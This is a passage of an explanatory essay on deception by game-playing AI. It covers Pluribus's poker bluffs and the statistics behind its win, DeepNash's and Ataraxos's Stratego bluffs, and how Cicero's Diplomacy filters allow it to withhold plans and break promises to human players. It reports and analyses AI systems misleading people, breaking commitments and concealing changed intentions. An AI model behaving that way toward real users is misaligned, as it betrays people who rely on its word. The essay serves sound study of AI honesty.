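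The statistical evidence is less decisive. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was winning (a one-tailed test) and got a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97, just including zero. The evidence against single humans is a little stronger (p = 0.014), although Ferguson's own loss of 25 ± 20 (one standard error) was not significant.

Paterson and Sanders go further and call the win over five professionals contentious, because Pluribus lost chips. Its reported profit appears only after an adjustment for luck called AIVAT. AIVAT estimates how many chips Pluribus would win on average, by correcting for the luck of the deal and for Pluribus's own random choices. Poor estimates of what each action is worth would make the correction less precise, but would not bias it in Pluribus's favour. Paterson and Sanders misunderstand AIVAT as a score for how closely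 Pluribus followed a perfect version of itself.

According to Brown and Sandholm, AIVAT reduces the variance about ninefold, so the standard error of the raw result would be about three times larger, or roughly 75. A program that really wins 48 units per hand would still lose a match of this length about a quarter of the time. The raw loss is therefore weak evidence against Pluribus, and 10,000 hands are too few to reliably detect an edge of this size without an adjustment like AIVAT.

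### Pluribus's bluffs on record

Carnegie Mellon University published videos of a few of Pluribus's hands against professionals. In one, Pluribus wins with what the university calls a "massive bluff". In another, it sets a trap, which in poker usually means playing a strong hand weakly so that others put more money in. In a third, it calls a professional who was probably bluffing. The university picked these hands as highlights, so they can't be used to estimate how often Pluribus bluffs.

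The players noticed Pluribus's bet sizes, as they had with Libratus. Michael Gagliano, one of the 13 professionals, said Pluribus made several plays that humans "simply are not making at all", especially in its bet sizing. It also made far more "donk bets" than the professionals did. A player makes a donk bet by ending one round with a call and then opening the next with a bet, which most players consider a mistake. Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was its use of mixed strategies. He said human players also try to randomise, but most can't do it consistently.

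The 10,000 hands from Pluribus's match against five professionals are public, unlike the Libratus hands, but the main independent analysis of them does not measure bluffing. *Rational AI* (Haaf, Singh and colleagues, 2021) covers only whether players folded or played on before the first shared cards appeared. Pluribus folded 74% of the time and the humans 73%, so Pluribus wasn't simply playing more hands than they were. Counting bluffs would require deciding which hands were weak when each bet was made, which is hard because a hand that is losing may need only one more card to win.

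Haaf and colleagues also report that Pluribus became more cautious after a win or a loss, while the humans took more risks. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy, so it was not reacting to the previous hand. Something else probably differed between those hands, such as how the humans were playing.

### What the programs could not do

Libratus and Pluribus can't talk. They can only fold, call or bet, so they have no way to lie or break a promise. The organisers told Elias and Ferguson that Pluribus would ignore how long they took to decide, so the two players couldn't send it messages through their response times either. The programs' games can't show whether they would make false statements if they could talk.

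Pluribus also does not adapt its bluffing to its opponents. It won't bluff someone more often because they fold too much, as a human who noticed the habit would. Brown and Sandholm designed it this way, arguing that a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable in turn, and that existing methods needed too many hands to learn an opponent's habits.

Paterson and Sanders took the other approach with their program, Patrick, which adjusts to the type of player it faces, for example by raising more often against players who give up their forced bets too easily. Over 64,267 hands of online poker with blinds of one and two cents, it won 3.7 big blinds per 100 hands after fees. Its opponents were much weaker than Pluribus's, so the result doesn't show that adapting works better. But a program like Patrick bluffs a particular person because that person is likely to fold,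 which is closer to what people usually mean by deception.

Pluribus also has no equilibrium guarantee, since that holds only with two players, and with six, regret minimisation may not even reach an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and try to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one and chooses a spot from it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. There is no proof that Pluribus bluffs at the right rate, so the evidence for its strategy is its results. Les, who had also played Libratus, said he tried his best to find a way to exploit Pluribus and failed.

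### Does the program treat a bluff as a lie?

Brown told the BBC, in remarks that appear in ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither shaken nor stirred*, that people think of bluffing as a very human trait but it is really mathematical behaviour. He said the bot doesn't view a bluff as deceptive or dishonest, and that "it's just the way to make the most money". *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), which studies a much smaller poker game, likewise describes bluffing by such programs as a by-product of optimal play rather than psychological manipulation.

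Brown's remark fits how regret minimisation works, but saying that the bot doesn't view bluffing as dishonest is a little misleading, since it could suggest that the bot had considered the question. Pluribus has no concept of honesty. The remark also concerns only the program, and its bluffs can still give a professional a false belief.

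## How did DeepNash learn to mislead opponents at Stratego?

Before it acts, Pluribus calculates what it would do with each of the 1,326 hands it could be holding. A Stratego program can't do this, because one player can arrange 40 pieces in about 10<sup>33</sup> ways (10<sup>66</sup> counting both players' arrangements together). At a billion arrangements a second, a program would need millions of times the age of the universe to go through one player's arrangements once.

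### Why poker methods did not scale

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that tracking every possible hand takes more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so the method works only when little is hidden.

Stratego games are also longer, often taking hundreds of moves, whereas a poker hand ends after a few decisions. A program that loses on move 400 learns very little about whether a chase on move 60 was a mistake. Perolat and colleagues estimate that the game tree, which contains every possible course of play, has about 10<sup>535</sup> nodes, against 10<sup>164</sup> for no-limit hold'em. They add that Stratego doesn't break up easily into smaller problems. Libratus could solve the end of a poker hand separately, but in Stratego a piece that hasn't moved all game may be a Bomb, the Flag or a General,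 and the right move can depend on which it is.

DeepNash therefore doesn't search ahead. A neural network takes in the position and gives a probability for each legal move, and DeepNash picks a move at random with roughly those probabilities. The input covers DeepNash's own pieces, the last 40 moves, and the ranks that each piece on either side could still have, given what both players have seen. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) calls the method "model-free", meaning that DeepNash doesn't explicitly try to work out what the opponent's hidden pieces are.

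### Regularised Nash Dynamics

The network learns by playing against itself, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In games with hidden information, simply shifting probability towards moves that have been winning tends to make the players' strategies cycle rather than settle.

Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, where Ann wants the coins to match and Bob wants them to differ. Ann starts by playing heads 90% of the time, and Bob plays heads half the time. Bob learns to play tails. Once he mostly plays tails, Ann does better with tails too, so she switches, and then Bob moves back towards heads. In a standard model of this kind of learning, called replicator dynamics, an action gains probability in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average. In this model, each player's share of heads swings between 90% and 10% forever.

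Counterfactual regret minimisation deals with the cycling by averaging all the strategies it has tried. That is awkward with a large neural network, because averaging the outputs of thousands of past versions means storing them or training another network to imitate them. DeepNash's algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics, changes the game so that learning settles down by itself. It repeats three steps:

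1. It takes a reference policy for each player and changes the rewards, so that players pay a penalty for moving away from their references.
2. It lets both players learn in the changed game until their strategies stop moving. This is the fixed point.
3. It makes the fixed point the new reference and goes back to the first step.

If a player makes move *a* and the opponent makes move *b*, the changed reward is

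*r*′ = *r* − η log(π(*a*) / ρ(*a*)) + η log(π(*b*) / ρ(*b*)).

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, π is the current probability that the player making a move chooses it, ρ is the probability of that move under the player's reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. A player loses reward each time they make a move that they now choose more often than the reference policy does, and gets a small bonus for making one they choose less often. The last term adds each player's penalty to the other's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum.

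The table shows what happens in matching pennies from the same starting point, with η = 1 and natural logarithms.

| Fixed point | Ann plays heads | Bob plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start (first reference) | 90% | 50% |
| After 1 round | 77% | 25% |
| After 2 rounds | 53% | 23% |
| After 4 rounds | 35% | 48% |
| After 6 rounds | 49% | 58% |
| After 8 rounds | 54% | 51% |

At the first fixed point, Bob plays tails three quarters of the time, so tails would earn Ann about a penny more per round than heads. She doesn't move further towards tails because her reference is only 10% tails, and the penalty for departing from it exactly cancels the gain. When 77% becomes her new reference, the old penalty disappears and she can move again. The strategies still circle, but in smaller and smaller circles that close in on half heads and half tails. There, the strategies equal their references, so there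 is no penalty and the players have reached an equilibrium of the original game.

Perolat and colleagues show that this works for two-player zero-sum games when each step is exact, but DeepNash's network can only approximate the fixed points. Stratego is also too large for anyone to calculate how far the final strategy is from an equilibrium. Training took about 5.5 billion games. Sokota and colleagues estimate that it cost $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices, based partly on a DeepNash researcher's recollection that training lasted two to three months.

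DeepNash learned to bluff in self-play, but DeepMind's team made some corrections by hand. After the main training, they removed moves that still had tiny probabilities, since a single blunder can lose a long game. They also wrote several rules that apply during play, including one about memory that is meant to stop DeepNash from bluffing inconsistently. If DeepNash has been playing a weak piece like a strong one, suddenly playing it differently gives the bluff away.

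### Results against programs and people

Perolat and colleagues tested DeepNash against eight existing Stratego programs, several of which had won the Computer Stratego World Championship.

| Opponent | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Master of the Flag | 30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Demon of Ignorance | 800 | 97.1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Asmodeus | 800 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
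| Celsius | 800 | 98.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Celsius1.1 | 800 | 97.8% | 0% | 2.2% |
| PeternLewis | 800 | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Vixen | 800 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These programs played at an amateur level at best, so DeepNash's games against humans are more informative. In April 2022, it played 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and won 42 (84%). This put it in the top three of both the 2022 and all-time rankings.

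Sokota and colleagues think the Gravon result overstates DeepNash's strength. Most serious players had left the site by then, and only 25 appear in its final ranking for 2022. The opponents didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep attacking it. A person who plays a stranger once also has little chance to learn how often the stranger bluffs.

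Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of the DeepNash paper, expected DeepNash to do very well at the human World Championship. DeepMind demonstrated it at the 2023 event, where it won 19 games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. In the long run, an equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games against any opponent, counting draws as half a win. These losses therefore suggest that DeepNash's strategy was some way from an equilibrium, although 28 games is a small sample.

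### What DeepNash's opponents were led to believe

DeepNash varies its starting arrangement from game to game. It nearly always puts the Flag in the back row and often surrounds it with Bombs, but sometimes it leaves the Flag without them. Only a Miner can remove a Bomb, so an opponent who assumes that the Flag is behind Bombs may use Miners to remove Bombs that protect nothing. The variation makes what the opponent learned in earlier games less useful, much as a poker player's mixed strategy does, but it doesn't create any particular false belief.

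In one game against a human, DeepNash lost a 7 and an 8, among other pieces, early on. The human still had every piece ranked 7 or higher and was well ahead on a count of pieces. But the fights had shown DeepNash where the human's 10, 9, an 8 and two 7s were, while its own most important pieces were still hidden. Its network estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won. The sacrifices didn't misrepresent anything, though the opponent may have felt safer than they were.

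In another position, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it gave that move almost no chance of being played. Perolat and colleagues suggest that keeping the 9's identity secret was worth more than the 6. This is closer to misleading the opponent, who might reasonably conclude that a piece that passes up an easy capture is too weak to make it. The move makes a strong piece look weak, so it is not a bluff in the narrow sense.

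In its clearest bluff, DeepNash used a Scout to chase a piece it knew was an 8. A Scout ranks 2 and would have lost the fight, but the human player didn't know what the piece was. DeepNash had already lost its only 9, so its 10 was the only piece it had left that could beat an 8 outright. According to Perolat and colleagues, the player was convinced that the Scout was the 10 and tried to lure it towards the Spy, which can capture a 10 if it attacks first. The Spy attacked the Scout and lost. DeepNash had risked one of its eight Scouts and removed the only movable piece that could have beaten its 10 outright.

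Attacking with a Spy makes sense only against a 10, so the opponent's move is good evidence that the bluff made them mistake DeepNash's piece for a 10.

In the last case, DeepNash moved an unidentified Scout close to the opponent's known 10. A piece that approaches a 10 looks like a Spy, because hardly any other piece has a reason to do so. A Spy next to a 10 is a serious threat, so the move made DeepNash's position look stronger than it was. A few moves later, DeepNash captured a 5 that might otherwise have taken the Scout, and it kept the Scout's identity hidden. The evidence that the opponent held a false belief is weaker here, because Perolat and colleagues say only that the opponent could easily have mistaken the Scout for a Spy.

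### Whether "deception" describes the program

Perolat and colleagues caution that they describe these games as a human observer would, so words such as "deception" are not claims about what goes on inside DeepNash. The caution is reasonable, because DeepNash's training never rewarded it for changing an opponent's beliefs. Chases like the Scout's had led to wins against copies of itself, which had presumably learned to treat such a pursuer as dangerous.

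But the caution applies only to DeepNash. The human who lost the Spy almost certainly had a false belief, and DeepNash's moves caused it. Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't require intent, so the chase counts as deception if DeepNash systematically causes false beliefs in this way.

DeepNash's bluffing also partly reflects what the opponent can know, so it is more than a coincidence that observers interpret as bluffing. The network's input includes which ranks each of its own pieces could still have from the opponent's point of view. A Scout that has moved several squares at once has revealed its rank, since no other piece can do that, and the network can tell it apart from a Scout that might still be a 10. The network can therefore learn to bluff only with pieces whose identity is still in doubt, though this does not amount to a model of what the opponent believes.

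Like the videos of Pluribus, these examples are highlights, so they can't show how often DeepNash bluffs or how often its bluffs fail. Because DeepNash plays partly at random, anyone who looks through enough of its games will find some moves that look cunning by chance.

### Ataraxos and other later programs

DeepNash is no longer the strongest Stratego program. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues' Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more titles than any other player. Niemeijer knew that its strategy was fixed and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, so the test was much harder than DeepNash's games on Gravon. At that year's World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

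Its training cost less than $8,000. Like DeepNash, it learns by self-play with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. For its moves, however, the reference policy never changes. That policy picks a movable piece at random, then a random move for it. As training goes on, the penalty weakens and the learning steps get smaller.

Ataraxos also searches during play, which DeepMind's team had ruled out for DeepNash. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, which lets Ataraxos sample possible arrangements instead of going through them all. It plays out its candidate moves from 1,000 of these samples, up to 40 moves ahead, in a little over a second. The second network learned from games between copies of Ataraxos, so it predicts the pieces a copy would have rather than those Niemeijer would have. Ataraxos does not adjust its bluffs to the person it is playing.

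Ataraxos's input contains more about how its own pieces look to the opponent than DeepNash's does. For each of its pieces, the input includes the probability of every rank given what the opponent can see, calculated as if both players arranged and moved their pieces at random. It also records which enemy pieces each of its own pieces has threatened, run from or declined to attack. Human players infer ranks from the same clues. If an Ataraxos Scout has chased an 8, the chase stays in the input for the rest of the game, which may be why Ataraxos doesn't need a hand-written rule to keep its bluffs consistent. The probabilities don't estimate what a real opponent thinks, since no good player assumes that the other side moves at random.

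Players told Sokota and colleagues that Ataraxos's pieces are hard to read. They said it uses some bluffs less than humans do but also uses others that humans consider far too risky. In the paper's words, it "feels preternaturally lucky". A program that bluffs at a good rate would probably give this impression, because opponents would often misjudge when it was bluffing. But these are impressions, and the paper gives no bluffing rate. Its closest measure is how random the program's arrangements and moves are during training, and a program can be random without bluffing. Ataraxos also beat three top players, including Niemeijer, at Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. Barrage demands more bluffing, but the paper doesn't count the program's bluffs there either.

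AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* is a public archive of all 20 games, and a researcher could use it to count how often an unidentified piece moves next to a known piece that would beat it. This should be easier than counting bluffs in poker, because a Stratego piece keeps the same rank all game. Some of these pieces would just be passing by, so the researcher would also need to check how often pieces the opponent has already identified make the same kind of move.

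A program has also reached superhuman play at Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players build up armies on a grid and see only the area around their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained the program only on wins and losses. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. They write that feints arise naturally in the game, since an attack on one side can hide a larger one on the other, but they don't measure how often their program feints. They did find that one part of the network seems to track where the enemy base is, which is different from tracking what the opponent believes. After the armies have met but before the base is visible, this part points to the right area or one next to it on 79% of turns.

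Even chess programs bluff when the board is partly hidden. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, show a position in which their program, Obscuro, captures with a bishop on a square it knows its opponent is defending. The opponent can't see whether Obscuro's queen is guarding the bishop, so they would risk losing their own queen by taking it. In ordinary chess, the opponent would see that the bishop wasn't guarded by the queen and take it.

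## How was Cicero designed to be honest?

A poker or Stratego program can learn all it needs by playing against itself, but a Diplomacy program also has to talk to people. In earlier research, programs that learned to communicate through self-play used language that people couldn't understand. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes a self-play program that, even without messages to handle, did badly in games with several people because it had not learned what human allies expect, although it was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy.

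Cicero therefore also learned from people, using 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included messages, almost 13 million in all, and some of the messages were lies. To make Cicero fluent without making it lie, Meta's team built one part to choose moves and another to write messages about those moves.

The motive was partly practical. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, one of the designers, as saying that the team abandoned deception because Cicero was bad at estimating how much a particular lie would hurt it later.

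### The plan behind a message

Suppose Cicero is playing France and is about to write to England about Belgium, a supply centre that nobody holds yet. France has an army in Picardy and England has a fleet in the North Sea, both next to Belgium.

Cicero first uses a neural network trained on human games to estimate how likely each player is to make each move, based on the board and Cicero's conversations. This imitation network is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the network gives England a 94% chance of shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England never agreed to this, but the network now estimates an 85% chance that the army will go to Belgium. In human games, such thanks nearly always follow a real agreement, so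 the network treats them as evidence of one.

A planning algorithm called piKL corrects for this by assuming that players also care about their score. It looks for the policy π (a probability for each possible move) that maximises

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ∥ τ).

Here *u*(π) is the player's expected share of the final score, given what the others are likely to do. τ is the imitation network's probabilities, and *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from them. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing. DeepNash's training used a similar penalty, but DeepNash kept replacing its reference policy, whereas Cicero's reference policy always stays close to human play.

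For fixed predictions about the other players, the best policy gives each move *a* a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from that move. Say the imitation network gives England an 80% chance of keeping an agreement and a 20% chance of breaking it, and breaking it would raise England's expected score by 0.05. (The whole game is worth 1, so an average player gets about 0.14.) With λ at 0.3, the chance of a betrayal rises only to 23%. With λ at 0.01, it rises to 97%. Cicero can't know how calculating a particular player is, so the algorithm draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which it scales up in positions where the outcome is very uncertain.

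The planner considers one other player at a time. Over 256 rounds, it adjusts both players' policies to each other and averages the results. It uses only the messages those two players have exchanged, because if France and England discuss an attack on Germany, the prediction for Germany should not assume that Germany has heard about it.

Cicero then chooses its own move, the one with the highest value of

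*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003.

The second term is the only direct link between Cicero's move and what it has said, and the link is weak. Suppose Cicero has promised to support England into Belgium, and the imitation network assigns a 60% probability to a human in this position giving the support and 5% to them taking Belgium for France. The term then favours the promised move by about 0.0075, or three quarters of a percentage point of the final score. If taking Belgium would improve Cicero's expected score by more than that, it does so. Cicero mostly uses larger values of λ when predicting other players' moves, so it generally predicts that they will stick to the conversation more closely than it does.

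The term rewards doing what a human would probably do after the same conversation. Humans sometimes betray each other, so the term doesn't reward keeping promises as such, either.

Next, the planner picks a move for England to go with Cicero's own. It chooses the best move for Cicero among those that England is reasonably likely to make and that people would plausibly discuss at this point. These two moves and a forecast of the next turn or so form the intent. More exactly, a message's intent is the set of moves that sender and recipient would most likely make if nobody said anything further. In the example, the army in Picardy supports the English fleet into Belgium.

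### Training the language model to match the plan

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes the message based on the board, the recent moves, Cicero's conversations and the intent. For example, it might write an offer to support England's move into Belgium.

Training the model required millions of human messages, each labelled with an intent. Using the moves that players actually made at the end of the turn as labels would have been a problem, because people lie and change their plans. If a player promised support and then attacked, labelling the promise with the attack would teach the model to promise support when it was planning to attack.

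Meta's team trained a separate network, the intent model, to infer players' moves from their conversations. It learned only from turns that a lie detector classified as truthful. For each turn, the detector estimated how likely any player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates.

The detector looked for situations in which a player would be likely to accuse another of lying, whether or not anyone did, so it could catch betrayals that the victim never mentioned. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in Communications of the ACM, instead describe the method as searching later conversations for actual accusations. The detector found broken commitments rather than lies, since a sincere promise that fell through would provoke the same complaint, and a lie with no visible effect on the board probably wouldn't.

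The intent model labelled each message using only the conversation up to that point. Brown and colleagues added two invented messages to the end of that conversation, in which both players said they had entered the orders, so the model predicted the moves that would follow if both players had agreed and stopped talking. They checked the method on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The simplest version of the intent model found the right orders 77% of the time, and the full version 97%. Leaving out the suspicious turns accounted for the last four percentage points.

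The language model then learned to reproduce the human messages from these labels. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues accuse Cicero of lying and write that Meta trained it on a truthful subset of the data. That is true only of the intent model, and the language model's training data still included the lies. This may not matter much, because a false promise of support would normally be labelled "support", as if the player had meant it. The language model therefore learned to write such a promise when the plan was to give support.

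During play, the planner supplies the intent, and Cicero's part of it is always the move it would make if the turn ended then. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, another of the designers, describing the result: "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take".

Two Diplomacy experts on Meta's team tested this by judging unfiltered messages in 126 positions. They rated 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a model given the board but not the plan.

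### What the filters remove

The language model writes several candidate messages, and Cicero passes them through a series of filters.

| Filter | What it removes | How often it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Messages that any of 16 classifiers considers garbled or mistaken | 53% of messages in live games |
| Intent correspondence | Messages that make Cicero's planned move seem less likely | 19% of messages in live games |
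| Value | Messages that would lead the recipient to act against Cicero's interests | Set to apply about 15% of the time |
| Simple rules | Repeats, very short messages, rude language and off-topic claims | 15% of a sample of 1,330 messages |

The intent correspondence filter is the one most directly related to honesty. It uses a network that predicts moves from conversations to estimate how likely Cicero's planned move is before and after the candidate message. If the message lowers that probability by more than a small threshold, the filter rejects it. For example, it should reject a promise to leave Belgium alone if Cicero plans to move there.

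Brown and colleagues tuned the filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Experts found that 20 of these messages contradicted the plan behind them. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) but also removed about 240 of the other messages (24%), so about 19 in 20 of the messages it rejected were consistent with the plan. Meta's team accepted this because losing a harmless message does little harm. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five more games agreed that most rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but thought the conversation was better without them.

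Of the roughly 760 messages that passed, seven were contradictions. If Cicero's later games were similar, about one message per game contradicted its plan at the moment of sending. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be between about 40% and 85%.

The filter checks only Cicero's own move in the current turn. It doesn't check promises about later turns, reports of what other players have said, or claims about Cicero itself. The language model had learned from people who chatted about their lives and internet connections, so it sometimes did the same. To limit this, Meta's team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game".

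Cicero can also contradict its own earlier messages. Meta AI (2022) gives an example from a test game in which Cicero, as Austria, suggests that Italy move to Venice and later tells Italy that it doesn't like the idea.

When Cicero plans an attack, a message that honestly reflects its plan might warn the victim. The value filter is meant to reduce this risk. It estimates how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's moves, and what Cicero's planned move would then be worth. If the best and worst candidates differ enough in value, Cicero discards the bottom three and picks at random from the rest. When experts compared selected and discarded messages and had a preference, they preferred the selected one 62% of the time.

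This allows Cicero to mislead people without making a false statement. The designers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, acknowledged that Cicero might "strategically withhold details of its plans" when it chooses to attack a player. Unlike Pluribus and DeepNash, Cicero estimates how a message will affect a particular opponent's moves. The value filter can therefore select a message because it will encourage a mistaken move, which is closer to intentional deception than anything in the poker programs.

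### How a promise can fail when every message is honest

Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. A message only has to match the plan at the time of writing.

In the Belgium example, Cicero plans in the first minute of a five-minute turn to support the English fleet from Picardy, and tells England so. In the second minute, Germany offers to support a French move into Belgium from Holland. The planner runs again and finds that taking Belgium is now worth three percentage points more than supporting England. The dialogue term favours the promise by only 0.75 points, so Cicero drops its plan to support England, decides to move into Belgium and accepts Germany's offer.

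In the fourth minute, England asks whether they are still working together. The correspondence filter rejects a candidate message that confirms the support, because it contradicts the new plan. The value filter rejects another that says truthfully that France is taking Belgium, because England might respond by sending the fleet into the English Channel and threatening the French coast. A third message, which asks what England is planning in Norway, passes both filters, and Cicero sends it.

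When the players reveal their orders, the French army moves into Belgium with German support, and the English fleet is left outside. Everything Cicero told England and Germany matched its plan at the time, but it has broken its commitment to England. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes the same kind of failure, in which a player's intent changes and the player doesn't say so.

A person who wanted to be fair to England would have sent a correction, but Cicero has no mechanism for this. A separate network determines whether Cicero writes to each player. It takes the board and the conversation as input, but not Cicero's intent, so a change of plan doesn't prompt a message. Brown and colleagues added a rule that makes Cicero try to contact a player when its initial plan for the turn involves cooperating with them, but they added no rule for when it drops such a plan.

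The need for speed created another gap. Turns lasted five minutes, and Cicero would never have managed to send a message if every incoming one had made it start again. Meta's team therefore gave each conversation its own machine, which restarted only when the other player in that conversation wrote. If an offer from Germany changed Cicero's plan, the machine writing to England could still finish a message based on the old plan, and that message could be false when Cicero sent it.

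Promises about later turns are tied even less closely to Cicero's plans. To save time, the planner chooses moves only for the current turn, and an imitation model predicts what a human would be likely to discuss about later ones. If Cicero offers England help against Germany next year, the offer reflects a prediction of human play rather than a plan that Cicero has evaluated. The next year, the planner starts again from scratch. MetaAI_Official added that Cicero's networks usually receive only the last few turns of conversation as input, so an old promise may no longer be included.

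Cicero also doesn't consider how breaking a promise will affect a relationship. It reasons about messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and it estimates how good a position is from the board and recent moves, without any messages. If France breaks a promise to England, those estimates are the same as if France had made the same moves without promising anything. A human player would expect England to be angrier after the broken promise.

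### Is matching the current plan enough?

*We Need to Talk About Cicero* argues that it isn't, because an intention has to have some stability. Its example is a pair of friends looking for a flat together. If one has secretly signed a lease elsewhere and lets the other keep looking, that is deception. If they agree on a flat and one then gets a dream job in another town, dropping out is a real change of mind, but a decent person would tell the other straight away.

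Cicero's rule forbids it to promise something it is not planning, which rules out an explicit lie by the first friend. But the rule does not distinguish between someone who gets the job and says nothing for weeks and someone who calls at once, as long as neither says anything false. The value filter makes this worse by favouring silence when a warning would hurt Cicero's position in the game.

The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Cicero "gamed" its honesty rule, as if it had found and exploited a loophole. Copies of Cicero exchanged no messages during self-play, because that would have taken too much computation, so the program had no chance to learn that breaking promises helps it win. The loophole was in the design from the start. No part of the training punished Cicero for lying either, so the title of Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* is a little misleading.

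*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who makes the more general point that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". The planner looks for good moves, the language model describes them accurately, and the value filter avoids giving secrets away. Each part of Cicero does something defensible, but together they can still leave England relying on support that isn't coming.

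Gwern also suspected that Cicero might have learned to favour statements that set up profitable betrayals several turns later. That seems unlikely, again because there were no messages in self-play. Within a single turn, though, the value filter chooses messages partly by what they lead other players to do.

### The 2022 league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta's team entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. It averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

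The league included newcomers as well as experienced tournament players, so the result shows that Cicero was strong in fast games, but not that it could beat the best players. Longer turns would probably have been harder for it because people would have had more time to question its mistakes.

Talking helped Cicero coordinate. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player's support matched a move that another player made. This happened 2.1 times per game with the orders Cicero would have given before any conversation, and 2.6 times with its final orders. The human players in the same games did this 3.5 times per game.

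The result can't show whether the honesty measures helped Cicero win, because Meta's team never tested a version without them against people. In simulated games against six programs that imitated human play, Cicero scored 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. But those programs responded mainly to the number of messages they received and hardly at all to the content, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of honesty.

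Cicero's opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Meta's team did not tell the players in these games. Brown and colleagues say this was because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected people to treat a known program differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players had said they tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

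Meta's team told all the players that Cicero was an AI once the research was over, and asked for a player's consent before publishing their conversations. No player had suggested during a game that Cicero might be an AI, although one said in a chat afterwards that one of its accounts might be a bot.

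## Did Cicero keep its word?

Meta's team concluded in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but admitted that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Meta's public statements emphasized Cicero's honesty more. Mike Lewis wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab", and Meta AI's *AI GAMEPLAY* presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics.

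Park and colleagues went through the transcripts of Cicero's games and called the AI "an expert liar". When the journal Patterns published their survey in 2024, Courthouse News quoted Park as saying Cicero "had learned to be a master of deception". The transcripts they worked from are incomplete because Meta released only conversations with players who had consented, according to *diplomacy cicero*, the notes that accompany Cicero's code.

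### The promises to England

Two of the cases come from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. In the first, Cicero and Germany agreed to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England seemed convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had French support.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They print a selection of the messages but not Cicero's intents or the orders for that turn, so their account does not show what Cicero was planning when it made the promise or what the French units then did. They report that Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

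In the second case, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, an area both sides keep their units out of. Soon afterwards it suggested to Germany that the two of them attack England. This looks like a plain betrayal, but the messages don't show whether Cicero was already planning the attack when it agreed to the zone.

### The pact with Russia and the girlfriend

In another game, Cicero played Austria and made a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia, but later attacked Russia. When the player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to collect some safe gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Park and colleagues reprint the exchange.

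Cicero clearly broke a commitment here, but its explanation is poor evidence of why. The planner gives the language model a set of moves without the reasons for them, and Meta's team lists explanations among the things that intents could not control. The model was trained on messages in which thousands of human players excused their betrayals, so it could write a plausible excuse for any attack. The excuse may even be true, since the planner predicts other players' moves, and an expected Russian attack can make it worthwhile to attack first. In that case, Cicero could have been planning to keep the agreement when it made it.

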